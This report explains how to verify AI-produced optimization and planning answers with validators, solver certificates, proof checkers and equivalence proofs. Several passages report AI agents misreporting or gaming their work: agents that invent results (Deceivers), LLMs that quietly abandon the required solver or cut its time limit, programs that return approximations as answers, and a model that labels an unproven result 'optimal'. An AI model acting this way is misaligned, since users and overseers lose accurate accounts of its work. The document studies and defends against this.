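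Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records of seven agent models at work: GPT-4o, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four sizes of Qwen-2.5. The tasks came from three benchmarks, with Agent-SafetyBench covering unsafe behaviour with tools, VitaBench covering errands such as food orders and travel bookings, and Deceivers covering agents that invent results when they can't finish a task. FormalJudge was on average 16.6% more accurate than LLM judges. Compared with a plain LLM judge, its average gain was about 28 percentage points on Deceivers, 16 on Agent-SafetyBench and 9 on VitaBench.

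These figures measure agreement with the majority vote of three frontier LLMs, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from formal proof. FormalJudge did better than an LLM that wrote its own checks in Python, but once the facts are fixed, ordinary code can compare $750 with $800 as reliably as Z3 can. Splitting a large question into small ones may have helped more.

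Z3 proves only that the listed facts satisfy or violate the listed rules. Nothing proves that the LLM split the request into the right rules or extracted the right facts, and Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to these two steps.

### Numbers for the power grid

A check can also apply to what an agent reports. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads. It correctly calculated the active power (900 watts) and the apparent power (913.2 volt-amperes), but gave the reactive power as 100 var. The square of the apparent power equals the sum of the squares of the other two, so the correct value is √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7 var. A reader would have had to redo the calculation to spot the error.

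Rojas and colleagues propose that an agent should report a number only if it came from a trusted solver or simulator and then passed verification. Verification covers physical limits, such as the permitted voltage range, and compares each number in the agent's answer with the solver's output. If any part fails, the agent has to report the failure instead of a number.

They tried this on charging schedules for electric cars. The agent, which used a solver, matched the best possible schedule and broke no hard limits on any of 20 days. An LLM working alone exceeded the site's 50-kilowatt limit and left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much charging demand unmet. On a harder task, repairing grids that had exceeded their operating limits after a fault, the agent succeeded in only 17 of 39 cases. The rule can't solve the other 22 cases, but it should stop the agent from presenting them as solved.

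A "trusted" tool here is one with explicit assumptions and results that engineers can check, though it can still be wrong. Such tools don't exist for every quantity. No solver can establish how much wind power there will be tomorrow, for example, so Rojas and colleagues would have the agent report a forecast with its uncertainty and the evidence for its accuracy, without labeling it as verified by a solver.

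### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a check for chatbots that answer questions about written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure of up to 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

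The service first has an LLM translate the policy into logical rules, which the customer's staff can review and correct. When the chatbot gives an answer, several LLMs (three by default) independently translate it into premises and a conclusion. If their translations agree, an SMT solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the policy.

An, Bayless and colleagues developed the service. Their paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, gives the example of a park with complicated prices. A senior visitor has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Admission costs $35.75 with the usual discount, fee and tax, but visitors can also buy credits for less than their face value. The solver found that spending $9 on credits reduces the total to $35.34, even though it also reduces the discount. The verdict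 was "satisfiable", which means that the answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it. Two Claude models had accepted the answer as valid.

An and colleagues do report a figure above 99%, but for a measure that they call soundness:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)
```

They tested the service on 1,689 decisions, 1,131 about correct answers and 558 about answers it should not have approved. The table compares it with a panel of three LLM judges that all had to agree, and with a hypothetical program that never approves anything.

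| | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Soundness | Share of all decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Three LLM judges | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

In this test, the service recognized about one in seven correct answers, and 94.4% of the answers it approved were correct. A customer could easily take "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that the service recognizes nearly all correct answers.

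An and colleagues accept the many rejections because a wrong approval does more harm than a rejection in regulated industries, and a rejected answer can go back for revision or to staff. They used policy translations that no person had reviewed. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 in 62 tests and raised the share of correct answers that were approved from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers had to settle questions that the policy left open, such as whether passengers who still travel after a five-hour delay can claim a refund.

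The service also explains its rejections, which helps the chatbot revise. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But retrying also gives wrong answers more chances to be approved. The service approved 1.8% of the answers it should have rejected. If a wrong answer were checked ten times and the errors were independent, it would have about a 17% chance of being approved at least once.

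An approval also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service returns its findings to the customer's application and doesn't block anything itself, so it works as a validator only if the application holds back every answer that lacks approval.

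### Acceptable plans and best plans

A plan that passes a check may still be worse than the best one, as the evacuation plan with 28 bus trips and 6 van trips was. The town could require every plan to get at least 1,000 people out, but to choose that minimum it would need to know roughly how many people can be evacuated. A minimum of 700 would accept a plan with 25 bus trips and no vans, which moves only 750 people, and a minimum of 1,100 would reject every plan. The most reliable way to find a sensible minimum is to run a solver on the problem, and the solver may then find the best plan anyway.

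Checking a proposal doesn't require people to agree on an objective. It also lets them review a set of rules once and apply it to thousands of proposals, whereas an LLM that formulates each decision from scratch can make a new mistake every time. Checking suits signalling data, where the main concern is whether the data comply with the standard. It suits electric car charging less well, because a schedule can stay below 50 kilowatts all night and still leave most of the batteries half empty.

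## What does a solver's answer prove, and how is the proof checked?

Simple arithmetic shows whether a plan meets the constraints. A solver can often also supply a certificate proving that no better plan exists, so the checker doesn't have to compare the plan with every other one. Checking the certificate usually takes far less work than finding the plan did. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) accordingly splits an optimality claim into two parts, a plan that reaches a certain value and a proof that no plan does better.

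### Proof by weighted sum

For the evacuation, the proof needs only the fuel limit and the bus requirement:

```
20 × (3b + v ≤ 90)   gives   60b + 20v ≤ 1,800
30 × (b ≥ 25)        gives   30b       ≥   750
subtracting          gives   30b + 20v ≤ 1,050
```

Every plan that meets the constraints also satisfies the last line, whose left side is the number of people moved, so no plan can move more than 1,050 people. The plan with 25 bus trips and 15 van trips moves exactly that many. Anyone can check this by hand, without knowing how the solver found 20 and 30.

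Every linear program that has a best plan also has a proof like this. Suppose the problem is to maximize *c·x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *d* and *x* ≥ 0. The proof is a list of weights *y*, one for each constraint, with *y* ≥ 0 and *A*ᵀ*y* ≥ *c*. For any feasible plan *x*,

*c·x* ≤ (*A*ᵀ*y*)·*x* = *y*·(*Ax*) ≤ *y·d*,

so *y·d* is a bound that no plan can exceed. Finding the weights with the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. The duality theorem says that this lowest bound equals the value of the best plan, so the proof never needs more than one weight per constraint.

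The weights are also the shadow prices. The weight of 20 means that one more unit of fuel would let the town move 20 more people. The weight of 30 means that requiring one more bus trip, which displaces three van trips, would result in 30 fewer people being moved. The trip limit has a weight of 0 because it isn't binding.

Shadow prices hold only within a range. With 100 units of fuel, the best plan fills all 50 trip slots, and the only use for more fuel is to replace vans with buses, which adds just 5 people per unit. A coordinator who multiplied 40 extra units by 20 would expect to move 800 more people, but the actual increase is 350.

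A similar proof can show that a problem is infeasible. With only 70 units of fuel, the plan must satisfy 3*b* + *v* ≤ 70. But multiplying the bus requirement by 3 gives 3*b* ≥ 75, and adding *v* ≥ 0 gives 3*b* + *v* ≥ 75, which contradicts the fuel limit. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever linear constraints conflict, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like this one. The three constraints in this proof are the same ones that formed the IIS for the mistyped fuel figure.

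### Why whole numbers need longer proofs

When variables must be whole numbers, a weighted sum of the constraints may not be enough to prove that a plan is the best. Suppose vans with wheelchair ramps arrive, so the town drops the minimum of 25 bus trips, and it has 91 units of fuel. With fractions allowed, the best plan is 20.5 bus trips and 29.5 van trips, which moves 1,205 people. The best whole-number plan, with 20 bus trips and 30 van trips, moves 1,200. No weighted sum of the constraints can prove a bound below 1,205, because the fractional plan satisfies all of them.

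Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. The number of bus trips is either at most 20 or at least 21, and each case has its own weighted sum:

```
b ≤ 20:   20 × (b + v ≤ 50)  + 10 × (b ≤ 20)   gives   30b + 20v ≤ 1,200
b ≥ 21:   20 × (3b + v ≤ 91) − 30 × (b ≥ 21)   gives   30b + 20v ≤ 1,190
```

Rounding gives a shorter proof here. Adding five times the fuel limit to 15 times the trip limit gives 30*b* + 20*v* ≤ 1,205, and dividing by 10 gives 3*b* + 2*v* ≤ 120.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 120, which means at most 1,200 people. Solvers add constraints derived this way, called cuts, to reduce the number of cases.

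A solver that stopped before taking either step would have proved only the bound of 1,205, which leaves a gap of 5 people.

A full proof has to justify every case the search ends in, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) reports that a plain version of branch and bound ended in 688,018 cases on vpm2, a benchmark problem from a set chosen for being easy.

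Checking can still be quick. *Golomb rulers with real marks* (2026) proves minimum lengths for rulers on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The search uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, but every final case comes with exact weights. A separate program checks the whole proof for ten marks in about three seconds and rejects it if a case is missing or a single weight has been changed.

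### Proof formats and their checkers

SAT solvers have the most established proofs. If a formula can be true, the solver returns values for the variables and anyone can try them out. If it can't, the solver has to prove that no values work. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof first adds "x" as line 5. If x were false, line 1 would make y true, which contradicts line 2. So x must be true. Line 3 then makes y true, which contradicts line 4, so no values of x and y make the formula true.

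DRAT, the older of the two main formats, lists only the new lines, so the checker has to search for the earlier lines that justify each one. An LRAT proof also lists those earlier lines (here 1 and 2 for the first step, then 5, 3 and 4), so the checker doesn't have to search. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) reports that, for its largest unsatisfiable formula, the standard DRAT checker would have needed more than 50 days, while a formally verified checker finished an LRAT proof in 50 minutes. The two proofs came from different solvers, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

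The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs since 2016, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026). *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof from CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, is now faster than solving the problem.

The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. The proof of one theorem about Pythagorean triples takes up almost 200 terabytes. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that avoids storing such files by checking each proof while the solver is still writing it. Szeider used it to check 174 terabytes of proofs for a theorem in geometry. In a more ordinary case, a solver took 294 minutes to find a proof of 58.7 gigabytes. An unverified program checked that proof in 11 minutes and a formally verified one in 43. Szeider's tool took 54 minutes, but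 it also turned the result into a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

VeriPB is a proof format for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the constraints are weighted sums. It suits many yes-or-no decisions, and *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) shows how to use it to certify that a classical planner's plan is optimal. The proofs are quick to write but slow to check. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that writing the proof added a median of 10.7% to the running time, while checking it took a median of nearly six times as long as solving. For another solver, *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that checking took a median of 43 times as long as solving, which it describes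 as too slow for practical use. Faster checkers may help. On one test problem in *PBLean* (2026), the verified checker CakePB needed less than a second.

For MILPs, the VIPR format allows the three kinds of step used in the proofs above: weighted sums, rounding and case splits. Since version 10.0, SCIP can calculate with exact fractions and write a proof in this format. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* reports that this is roughly ten times slower than using the default settings. With a limit of two hours per run on a standard benchmark, exact SCIP solved 161 runs and default SCIP solved 342.

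Another limitation of the VIPR proof is that it covers only the simplified problem that SCIP produces before it starts to branch. SCIP lets a checker confirm that the final plan is feasible for the original problem, but the checker couldn't tell from the proof if the simplification had wrongly removed a better plan.

These proofs can be huge too. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) split a problem about families of sets into 38 parts, and checking all the proofs took 1,970 seconds of computing time. Without the split, the single proof would have exceeded a terabyte.

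Users of commercial MILP solvers generally don't get such proofs. Almost all MILP solvers, including Gurobi in normal use, rely on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed precision. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* says that these solvers cannot, by design, produce verifiable certificates. These solvers do report the weights for linear programs, which a user can check up to rounding. But for a whole-number problem, the user has to trust the solver's claim that its answer is optimal or solve the problem again with another solver.

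Hoen and Gleixner suggest a compromise in which a fast solver does the search and a second program checks its cases afterwards. In their tests, fast arithmetic with careful rounding was enough to verify between 94% and almost 100% of the cases.

### How often are solvers wrong?

Because of rounding, MILP solvers accept small violations of constraints. SCIP's default tolerance is one millionth, so a plan that used 90.00000001 units of fuel would pass a limit of 90. That hardly matters for an evacuation, but it can matter when a formulation contains very large numbers. Suppose a constraint says that a warehouse can ship at most 1,000,000*w* crates, where *w* is 1 if the company builds it and 0 if not. A solver may treat *w* = 0.000001 as zero, which would let the plan ship one crate from a warehouse the company doesn't build.

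Commercial solvers also stop by default once the gap is small, between 0.0001% and 0.01%, so "optimal" may mean very slightly worse than optimal.

Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions that SCIP made during its search, using exact arithmetic where necessary. On 57 easy problems, they found no wrong decision in 55. On 50 problems chosen for their difficult numbers, they found none in 25 to 27, depending on the order of the variables and constraints. Most of the errors affected only a few cases, but some final answers were badly wrong. In each of these examples, the solver was looking for the smallest value:

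| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| dano3_4 (easy set) | 576.435224722 | 576.435224707 |
| bernd2 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
| alu10_7 | 83 | at least 1,243,230, or infeasible |
| ns1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| aim-200 | infeasible | 200 |

A stricter tolerance fixed some of these errors but made the search longer. The experiment used a stripped-down version of SCIP, so the rates may not carry over to commercial solvers. But Ihalainen and colleagues found nine wrong claims of optimality from Gurobi, a commercial solver, on four problems. Exact SCIP, which doesn't round, also gave four wrong results, presumably because of programming errors.

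SMT solvers are less prone to rounding errors, but they still have bugs. Researchers find these by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign that reported 135 bugs in compilers, solvers and other software, including 20 in the SMT solver cvc5. Many bugs only cause crashes. Soundness bugs are worse because they make the solver return a wrong verdict. The campaign found one in Z3, the solver that FormalJudge uses.

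Philipp found another bug when he asked Z3 for a set that contains 0, contains only numbers from 0 to 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. Z3 answered that no such set exists, but {0, 1, 2, 3} works. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports several such bugs in expensive commercial tools that chip companies use to approve designs.

The bugs that fuzzing finds show why a separate checker is worth having. Their number doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, because fuzzing deliberately uses unusual inputs.

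Checkers can be wrong too. Philipp tested one that accepted a final step with no justification and another that read the number −010 as −8 because of its leading zero. Formal verification can rule out most such errors, and it need not make the checker slow. Philipp had AI agents write an LRAT checker along with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. On one processor thread, it was as fast as the best unverified checker, and on eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time.

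### Proving that two formulations agree

The same problem can have many formulations, and some solve much faster than others. An AI agent may therefore rewrite a formulation that people have already approved. In the original evacuation, for instance, it could replace *b* with *e* = *b* − 25, the number of bus trips beyond the minimum:

```
maximize    30e + 20v + 750
subject to   3e + v ≤ 15
              e + v ≤ 25
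              e, v are whole numbers, zero or more
```

Every plan for one version converts into a plan for the other that moves the same number of people, so the rewrite is safe. A common test, solving both versions and comparing their best values, would miss a dropped trip limit, as would the reward in SIRL.

*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) replaces this test with a proof. An LLM agent writes both formulations in Lean, with symbols instead of particular numbers. It then has to prove that every plan for either version converts into a plan for the other, and that the conversion preserves the ranking of plans. Lean checks the proof, which holds for any data. FLARE could not prove that the version without the trip limit is equivalent to the other, because the two differ when fuel is plentiful.

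Robbins and colleagues tested FLARE on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of which did not match. Comparing the formulations' best values wrongly accepted 7 of the 12. FLARE judged all 54 pairs correctly, at an average cost of $1.18 and about seven minutes per pair. It also exposed nine errors in earlier AI-generated work, including five invalid cuts. One cut, for the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, banned three-city loops through the starting point. This is harmless when there are more than three cities, but when there are exactly three, it rules out every valid tour.

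The same LLM, Claude Opus 5, also judged all 54 pairs correctly without Lean, in 14 seconds for about 5 cents, so the proofs didn't improve accuracy on this small test. Their advantage is that users don't have to trust the LLM's judgement, which depended on the prompt. When the researchers let Claude make its own assumptions about the problems, it accepted invalid pairs in 6 of 36 judgements.

In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check formulations with their actual numbers filled in. Their checker confirms that any plan for the original problem converts into a plan for the rewritten one that is at least as good, and vice versa, which lets an agent discard pointless plans. An AI agent rewrote all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, shrinking one from 27.3 million nonzero coefficients to 138,331. The checker confirmed every rewrite, in a median of 0.3 seconds, though the largest certificate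 took up more than a gigabyte. The researchers prepared the certificates beforehand, and they leave having an agent do the whole job by itself to future work.

RPX could correctly accept the evacuation rewrite that omits the trip limit, but the approval would apply only to that day, with its 90 units of fuel, whereas a proof in FLARE applies to every day.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

A certificate applies to the problem the solver read, which may not be the problem in the file. Philipp tested an SMT solver called Sundance on an input that made temporary assumptions and then withdrew them. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, found a contradiction in the withdrawn assumptions and produced a proof. A formally verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for a different problem. Having the checker read the original input itself would fix this.

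The file may also not express what its author meant. Szeider warns that a correct SAT proof can establish a true theorem about the wrong formula. In mathematics, researchers can reduce this risk by stating the original question in Lean and proving that the formula represents it. People then only have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the question they meant to ask. A coordinator's request has no such formal statement. FLARE can compare a rewrite with an approved formulation, but someone has to approve that formulation first. Bai and colleagues say that faithful translation from natural language needs separate validation.

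If the AI leaves out the wheelchair constraint, the solver returns the plan that moves 1,200 people and includes 20 bus trips. Five times the fuel limit of 90 plus 15 times the trip limit equals 1,200, which proves that no plan can move more people. The proof is correct, but the plan has five fewer bus trips than it needs for the people who can only travel by bus.

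## Can the most capable AI systems now do without a classical solver?

The proof that no plan can evacuate more than 1,050 people uses two weights, 20 and 30. It would be just as valid if an LLM had found the weights or the coordinator had guessed them. There are therefore two separate reasons to use a solver. It may search better than the AI, though that can change with every new model. Its answer may also come with a proof that people can check, which is useful however good the AI is. For several years LLMs searched so badly that there was little need to distinguish these reasons.

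### When LLMs could not plan

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 on its own produced working plans for an average of only about 12% of problems across several kinds of task. LLMs did even worse when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated words but left the problems otherwise unchanged. A classical planner has no trouble with this change because it treats names only as labels.

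Several groups responded by moving the search to another program. In LLM+P, from 2023, an LLM translated a problem from ordinary language into the input format of a classical planner. The planner found a plan, and the LLM translated it back into ordinary language. A person still had to write the formal description of the available actions. SatLM and Logic-LM, from the same year, used LLMs to translate reasoning problems into logical formulas for existing solvers.

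LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the search to the LLM. The LLM proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics are programs that test firm requirements, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others judge style and may be LLMs. The LLM receives their objections and tries again until every critic accepts the plan. As with any validator, the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the planner is, and a better LLM needs fewer attempts. If an LLM can plan as well as a classical planner, LLM+P loses more of its appeal than LLM-Modulo does.

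By 2025 the best LLMs were getting close to doing without a classical solver. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested three of them in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, using problems from a recent planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner. All three LLMs still did worse when the names in the problems were disguised, but the drop was smaller than it had been for earlier LLMs.

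Even recent models search poorly when they can't reason before they answer. In *GraphDecisionBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 built round trips through 76 to 225 cities with its reasoning turned off, using about one call per city. All ten routes were valid, but they were 16% to 42% longer than the shortest route, and 29.5% longer on average. By comparison, always going to the nearest unvisited city typically gives routes about 25% longer than the shortest.

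### Three ways to write the program

An LLM that can run code can write a program to do the searching instead of searching one step at a time itself. The program can contain its own search method or call a solver. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared these options on 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and choosing sites for warehouses. They ran each problem with many sets of data, for 4,577 instances in total. To be correct, an answer had to meet the problem's constraints, and for 42 of the problems it also had to be the best possible.

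GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote programs in three ways. In plain Python, the LLM had to design the whole search itself. In Python with OR-Tools, it stated the variables and constraints through Python commands, and Google's OR-Tools solver did the search. In the third version, it wrote the problem in MiniZinc, a language made for describing constraints, and the same solver searched for the answer. The evacuation's fuel limit might look like this in each:

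```
Plain Python         for b in range(25, 31):
                         v = min(90 - 3*b, 50 - b)
Python + OR-Tools    model.Add(3*b + v <= 90)
MiniZinc             constraint 3*b + v <= 90;
```

In the plain Python version, the fuel limit, the trip limit and the minimum of 25 buses are all part of the calculation that finds the plan. In the other two versions, the fuel limit has its own line, which a reviewer can compare with the request.

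The LLMs had up to four rounds to repair programs that crashed, returned the wrong format or ran too slowly in a trial. They received no feedback on whether their answers were right. Each finished program then had 256 seconds per instance. These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex:

| | Correct | Wrong | No usable answer in time | Share of returned answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 81.2% |
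| Python + OR-Tools | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% | 89.3% |
| MiniZinc + OR-Tools | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% | 92.4% |

Python with OR-Tools produced the most correct answers for all three LLMs. The solver does the search, so the LLM only has to describe the problem. MiniZinc has the same advantage and uses the same solver, so Wang and colleagues attribute its lower score to the LLMs being less proficient in the language. Most of the missing answers were timeouts, which suggests that the LLMs' MiniZinc models were often valid but slow.

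The ranking changes when only returned answers count, because each method filters out different mistakes. A plain Python program returns whatever its procedure computes, which was sometimes a workable plan but not the best one. This kind of error almost disappeared with OR-Tools, which either proved the optimum or ran out of time. An answer from OR-Tools also has to satisfy every constraint that the LLM wrote. MiniZinc adds another filter by rejecting badly formed models before the solver starts. MiniZinc's lead may partly reflect selection, though, since the instances it timed out on were probably harder than the ones it answered.

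The wrong answers that remained when a solver was used came mostly from mistranslated descriptions. MiniZinc often returned no answer, but it was wrong on 4.3% of instances, so someone who has to act on an answer they can't check might reasonably prefer it.

The weakest model gained the most from a solver. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 29.1% of the instances right in plain Python and 43.9% with OR-Tools, and the share of its returned answers that were right rose from 60.9% to 83.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%.

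The researchers also had to stop the LLMs from abandoning the solver. Without an explicit ban, LLMs added code that ran their own search loop on hard instances when the solver call failed. They also often set their own time limits, which could cut the search short. In ordinary use, the person who asked for a solver's answer might not know that either had happened.

### Attempts to speed up the search

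In a second version of the experiment, the prompt also included a request for efficiency and suggestions of standard techniques that experts use to make solvers faster, such as tighter limits on variables, extra constraints that follow from the existing ones, and a better order for trying values.

The LLMs gained little from them, with a median speed-up between 3% and 12%. With plain Python or OR-Tools, 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved ran more slowly after the change. OR-Tools already does much of this work itself.

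How the request for speed affected correctness depended on the model. With OR-Tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 43.9% correct to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were right fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex rose slightly, from 70.2% correct to 71.1% with OR-Tools and from 52.2% to 54.1% with MiniZinc. The request was mainly a risk for the weaker model, though some of GPT-5.3-Codex's programs also got worse.

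A common mistake was adding a limit without checking that it was true. In the evacuation, the 25 required bus trips leave 15 units of fuel, so an agent could safely limit van trips to 15. If it miscalculated and set the limit at 10, the solver would report 27 bus trips and 9 van trips as the optimal plan, although this moves 990 people instead of 1,050. GPT-5.3-Codex could usually justify the limits it added, and the programs in which it used them became slightly more accurate on average. DeepSeek-V3.2's limits were more often unjustified, and its accuracy on those problems fell by 6.7 percentage points.

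Other changes altered the task itself. In plain Python, some programs replaced a complete search with a quick approximation but still returned the result as the answer. In two of its MiniZinc models, GPT-5.3-Codex switched from searching for the best plan to searching for any plan that reached a value it assumed was the best. This was rare, but accuracy on the two problems fell by an average of 33 points. The most common change in MiniZinc was to add redundant constraints. These sometimes helped the solver rule out bad options early and sometimes overwhelmed it, and it was hard to predict which would happen.

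Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs should write the variables, constraints and objective, leave the search to a solver, and have any speed-ups checked separately. Bai and colleagues' checker can do that check for rewritten MILPs. It would reject the version with at most 10 van trips because no plan that version allows is as good as the original plan for 1,050 people.

### Better algorithms and open problems

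This advice is based on models from around the start of 2026, and later ones are much better at designing searches. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested four models released between November 2025 and July 2026 on three families of problems that are easy to state but hard to solve exactly. In inventory control, a business decides how much to order before it knows the demand. In queueing control, a program decides which waiting job each server should handle next. In assortment problems, a shop chooses which products to offer when customers may switch from one to another.

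At the first of two levels, the model received one problem with all its numbers and returned a solution. At the second, it received only a description of the type of problem and rough ranges for the numbers, and had to write an algorithm that would solve any such problem within 30 seconds. The model had a single prompt with no hints and could run code.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the four, was on average at least as good as the best published method, or within 0.1% of it, in all ten classes of problem at both levels. The comparison was demanding because Baek picked the best published method separately for each instance. On six queueing problems where jobs return to the same server several times, the model's solutions cost 5.5% less on average, although two of the six were worse than the published ones.

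These algorithms were mostly adaptations of known ideas. The best one for a standard inventory problem was an existing ordering rule with an added term for how uncertain demand is. Such adaptations are useful even without a new principle, because choosing a suitable method and tuning it is a large part of what specialists do. The approach worked less well when the class of problems was too broad. For example, a single algorithm for all the queueing networks did much worse than separate ones for each type.

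None of the algorithms came with a guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions matched the exact optimum on some small problems, but Baek could confirm this only because an exact method had already computed that optimum. *ConstraintBench* (2026), which has LLMs answer optimization problems directly, also uses Gurobi to compute its reference answers.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra went further and proved that some answers were the best possible. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, tested it on open problems, meaning those with no proven optimum recorded in their library. Ten came from MIPLIB, the standard library of test problems for MILP solvers, and more came from libraries of other problem types. One agent worked on each problem, for about 30 minutes on average. The prompt included a file with the objective and constraints, and asked the agent to design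 algorithms for that problem and use them to find the best plan value and prove the best bound it could.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the results for an initial five MIPLIB problems:

| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | proved optimal | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | proved optimal | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | proved optimal | 34 minutes |
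| momentum3 | better plan and better bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | no improvement | 150 minutes |

The bab3 problem, which is to plan routes for work teams, has 393,800 variables. For bppc6-06, a packing problem, Gurobi took about 11 hours on 48 processor threads in 2019 to find a solution with a value of 208. GPT-6.2 Astra proved that 208 is the best possible. Gurobi's time and the agent's time measure different tasks, because Gurobi had to find the solution, while the agent had internet access and could look up the value it needed to prove.

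According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar MIPLIB results two weeks earlier with 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. That would be about when Anthropic released the model, on November 9.

Conventional solvers have therefore lost some of their advantage in search, and on some hard problems AI models now search better. But Rybin chose problems that solvers had failed to finish, so the results are weak evidence about the many problems that solvers finish quickly. A solver finishes the evacuation problem in a fraction of a second, and half an hour of a leading AI model's time would add nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra also used solvers itself, combining tree searches, specially designed proofs and rules of thumb with open-source software that solved intermediate linear programs.

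Another of Rybin's tests shows that a better objective value can come with a worse result. The agent had to set the 4.6 million parameters of a small image classifier to minimize a measure of its errors on the training images. The resulting classifier labelled every training image correctly but only about 70% of new images, compared with 85% for the baseline.

### Accepting an answer from any source

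How much proof an AI's answer needs depends on the claim. Arithmetic is enough to check a claim that a plan is better than the best one known. *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026) applies this test to 60 open MIPLIB problems. An agent succeeds if it beats the best recorded solution, or finds the first workable one, within 12 hours.

A claim that no better plan exists needs a proof, but an AI can make the claim correctly without one. *DecompGym* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 handled a problem about filling an order for cut pieces from as few lengths of stock as possible. There were too many ways to cut a length to list them all, so its program built up a limited set of cutting patterns and had Gurobi choose among them. The answer was 87 lengths. The program labelled it "optimal" because Gurobi had, but Gurobi had compared only plans that used patterns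 from that set.

The answer was right, but Gurobi had shown only that no plan using those patterns was better. A pattern outside the set might have saved a length. The missing step was to compare 87 with a lower bound that covers every possible pattern. For example, if the problem needs at least 86.4 lengths when fractions are allowed, a whole-number plan needs at least 87. After the benchmark's judge rejected the claim, Claude Sonnet 5 added this comparison and returned the same plan with a proof. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made the comparison on their first attempt.

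Both versions of the program passed tests of feasibility and objective value, so those tests couldn't distinguish a proven optimum from one found by luck. Under the benchmark's rule, a program should call its answer "feasible" unless it has closed the optimality gap. An agent reporting to a coordinator could follow the same rule, whether or not it used a solver.

The plan and the bound can also come from different sources. In the evacuation with 91 units of fuel and no bus minimum, an AI could supply the plan for 1,200 people and a solver could supply the bound of 1,205. The coordinator would then know that the plan evacuates at most 5 fewer people than the best possible plan, however the AI found it.

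An AI can supply the bound instead. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 derived and programmed limits on how good a schedule could be for certain factory problems. The researchers checked the proofs, wrote their own version of the calculations and validated it with two solvers.

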